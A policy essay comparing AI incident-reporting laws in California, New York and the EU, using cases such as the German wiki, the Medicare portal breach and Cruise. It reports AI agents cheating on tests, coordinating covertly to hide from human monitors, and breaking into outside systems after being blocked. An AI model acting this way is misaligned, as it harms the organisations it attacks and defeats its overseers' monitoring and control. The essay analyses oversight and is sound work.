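California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains these duties in more detail.

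| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Much the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
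| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act. In the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
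| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the state's reporting deadline as 15 days from the incident. But under the law's text, which CounselStack reproduces, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that never searches its transcripts can therefore avoid triggering the deadline.

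California's threshold is also high. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover 2026's best-known incidents. California's clause on deception comes closest to covering them, since some of the agents involved discussed how to hide from human monitors. But it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that.

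The financial penalties in the two states are small for companies of this size. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day in autumn 2026 on an AI-assisted search for past incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. California's maximum penalty equals about two days of that spending.

The public sees little of what the authorities receive. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. State officials can share them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) explains that even those copies may have details blacked out as trade secrets. From 2027, the state will publish a summary of the incidents.

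### Whether an authority can get the logs

None of these laws makes a developer attach its logs to a report. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The attorneys general of California and New York can demand documents when they investigate a possible violation, but they need some reason to start investigating.

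The EU has the strongest power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. This is broad enough to include logs, although it doesn't name them. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, and if the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it test the model itself. But the developer still searches for the records, so the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

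The EU AI Office first used its powers to request information in late August 2026. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.) Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office asked both companies about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act excludes research and testing on a model that isn't yet on the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

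### The German wiki

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. They shared answers to test questions, ways to cheat and advice on avoiding detection. The researchers who documented this counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Willison writes that a moderator cleaned up some of the posts as spam on 2 June.

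Two outside researchers discovered the edits, though people often credit Reuters. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found them in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. They shared their findings with Reuters, which published the story in early September and added that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI said its lawyers had not discouraged anyone from investigating.

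OpenAI gave several reasons for its silence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company publicly described the wiki activity as "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. OpenAI also said that the activity was not a security incident, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, and that the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend.

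The lack of a standard is a fair point. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. The argument from similarity is much weaker, because a second group of agents that set up a message board and evaded human control is evidence that the first was not a freak event. OpenAI was also judging the similarity for people who had seen neither set of records. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

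OpenAI sent the EU a report about the wiki. On 7 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that it had arrived but declined to say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent it in July or September. If OpenAI sent it in July, the reporting system worked and only the public wasn't told. If OpenAI sent it in September, it may have been responding to the news story.

The Commission said more about another case. A spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported its agents' intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

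On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed deadline, so the incidents that matter most to other people could take the longest to be published.

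### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian health website shows how long a report can take even when the developer decides to send one. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research public spending on medicine. When a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

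| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |
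| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the agent's activity only in a later review of billions of test and training runs. A California-style deadline of 15 days, starting on 12 August, would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent one, but would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay. California's actual law, SB 53, would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the portal held no patient records.

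OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learnt to inform people even when it has only partial information. Waiting for facts makes sense for a public report, which is hard to correct, but it makes much less sense for a warning to the owner of a vulnerable server. OpenAI could have told the agency in August that an OpenAI agent had got in and that details would follow.

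OpenAI's choice of recipient caused further delay. It wrote to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws, and the message was about a "security vulnerability". The message did say that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a small test file on the server, but a government may respond less urgently to a tip about a flaw than to news of a break-in by a foreign company's AI agent. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

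The government also had failings. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Albanese acknowledged the government's systems did not detect the breach. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. So OpenAI deserves some credit for a report it could have suppressed with little risk. By October it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Australia is considering a law that would make such reports mandatory, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome it.

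### Cruise and the missing fact

A prompt report to the right authority can still leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

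Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, described the collision but not the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging or the attempt to pull over before the company met regulators the next day. Staff planned to let officials learn of the dragging from a video of the crash. They played the video at those meetings but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it.

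California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had heard about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full recording, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise was fined $112,500 by the state's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million by NHTSA, and received a criminal fine of $500,000. Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024.

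Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled them. But in its settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. Prosecutors could reach a harsher conclusion than the investigators Cruise had hired. Cruise's report described the initial collision accurately, but this did not protect the company.

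The Cruise case also weakens the argument that a company's staff will expose a lie, since more than 100 people knew and none corrected the record in time. The omission came to light because two agencies compared what they knew, and one could then demand a recording that confirmed it. An AI agent's misbehaviour may be spread over thousands of transcripts, in which case a regulator would have no single video to request.

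### Victims, researchers and journalists

The organisations that agents attack have their own logs and no reason to protect the developer. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it linked to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the attack was not a successful hack and that the foundation, not OpenAI, revealed it.

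But victims often see only part of what happened. DseWiki's moderator saw spam, and Services Australia saw nothing. A small website may have no security staff, and even a large one may not be able to tell whose agent visited it.

Researchers and journalists can connect such traces. Von Arx and Slade Byrd used the wiki's public edit history and server logs, while Reuters found employees who could say what the company knew. But the developer may have no chance to correct errors before publication. OpenAI said it could not respond properly to the findings because both Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it see them.

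Public databases of AI incidents help people find patterns across many cases, but most depend on news stories, so they can't include incidents the press has missed. They can also introduce errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write summaries. The monitor has at least two entries for the wiki takeover. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. Both years are wrong, and a researcher who counted the entries would record two incidents instead of one.

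### Whistleblower channels

An employee can reveal an event that left no trace outside the company. If staff who work on serious safety risks report certain dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority, SB 53 forbids developers to punish them for it. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. The law protects employees who report a danger only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and it is unclear what the authorities will do with a report. Employees are also protected if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 itself. But an OpenAI employee who wanted to report the wiki takeover probably could not have relied on either ground,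 since the event was far from a catastrophe and the company had no clear duty to report it. Other California laws protect staff who report illegal conduct more generally, though they don't help much when the conduct is worrying but legal.

The EU offers somewhat more. Its AI Office has run an anonymous online channel since November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. That law also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act on their report. These protections still require a suspected breach, so they are only as broad as the duties in the Act.

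A whistleblower channel works best when the employee can point to a specific record, such as the transcripts from the test on 18 June, which a regulator can then demand under Article 91 or by subpoena. An employee who reports only general unease gives the regulator little to act on and may be easier for the company to dismiss as mistaken.

### METR's proposal for investigations

All these routes can show that an incident happened, but they rarely show why. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such cases. Under the proposal, outsiders would lead the investigation of the most serious incidents, or at least review it in depth.

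The proposal asks for much more than a copy of the developer's report. According to The Decoder, investigators would be able to:

- run every model involved, and see whether it misbehaves again in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct events;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, to find out how often the model had behaved this way in training.

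For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model. If the misbehaviour disappears, the removed data probably contributed to it. Retraining a large model could be very expensive, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It therefore suggests shorter initial investigations to establish the basic facts.

This access would let outsiders check whether the developer classified and described an event correctly, and whether its planned remedy addresses the cause. Suppose a developer reports that an agent broke into a server because of a badly worded instruction. Investigators could correct the instruction, run the model again a few hundred times and see whether the break-ins stop, which would give them evidence that even an honest written report can't provide.

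METR's plan has no legal force, and the developer would still have to notice the incident and invite the investigators in. In the Hugging Face investigation that followed, the investigators got far less than the proposal asks for. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that dozens of people with no relationship to the company should have as much time and access as they need. That would be better, but it would require a law to make companies accept it and public money to pay for it.

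### The case for confidential reports

There are good reasons not to publish every report immediately. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a way to run commands on a government server without a password. If OpenAI had published the details when it sent the email, attackers could have used them before anyone fixed the flaw. Engineers may also write more candidly if they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper or in court. A company that fears public blame may be tempted to classify borderline events as harmless.

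Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation can report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. NASA's system has collected more than two million reports, many of them about errors that nobody else would have noticed.

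This system lets pilots report near misses in confidence and protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, whereas an AI incident report usually comes from a company with legal and financial interests to consider. The system also does not cover accidents or crimes. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders, so the airline can't keep the crash to itself. The manufacturer's engineers help under the board's direction, and a court can't use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

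AI regulators could similarly let staff report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot punish them. When an event affected an outside organisation, regulators could give independent investigators access to the underlying records. The investigators could check whether the company's account matched its logs while keeping technical details secret.

Investigators could also look at the events the company decided not to report. Suppose a developer reviewed 1,000 flagged events in a year, classified all of them as too minor to report, and was wrong about 2% of them. An investigator who read 150 randomly chosen files would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one mistake. This would take a few weeks and would test whether the company classified events correctly, which no present reporting deadline does. The company would have to keep a file on each event it decided not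 to report, with its reasons.

Authorities can also publish more about confidential reports than they do now. They could usually publish the number of reports, the dates they arrived and the names of the companies without revealing anything an attacker or competitor could use. The European Commission could have announced the date of OpenAI's wiki report without releasing any of its contents.
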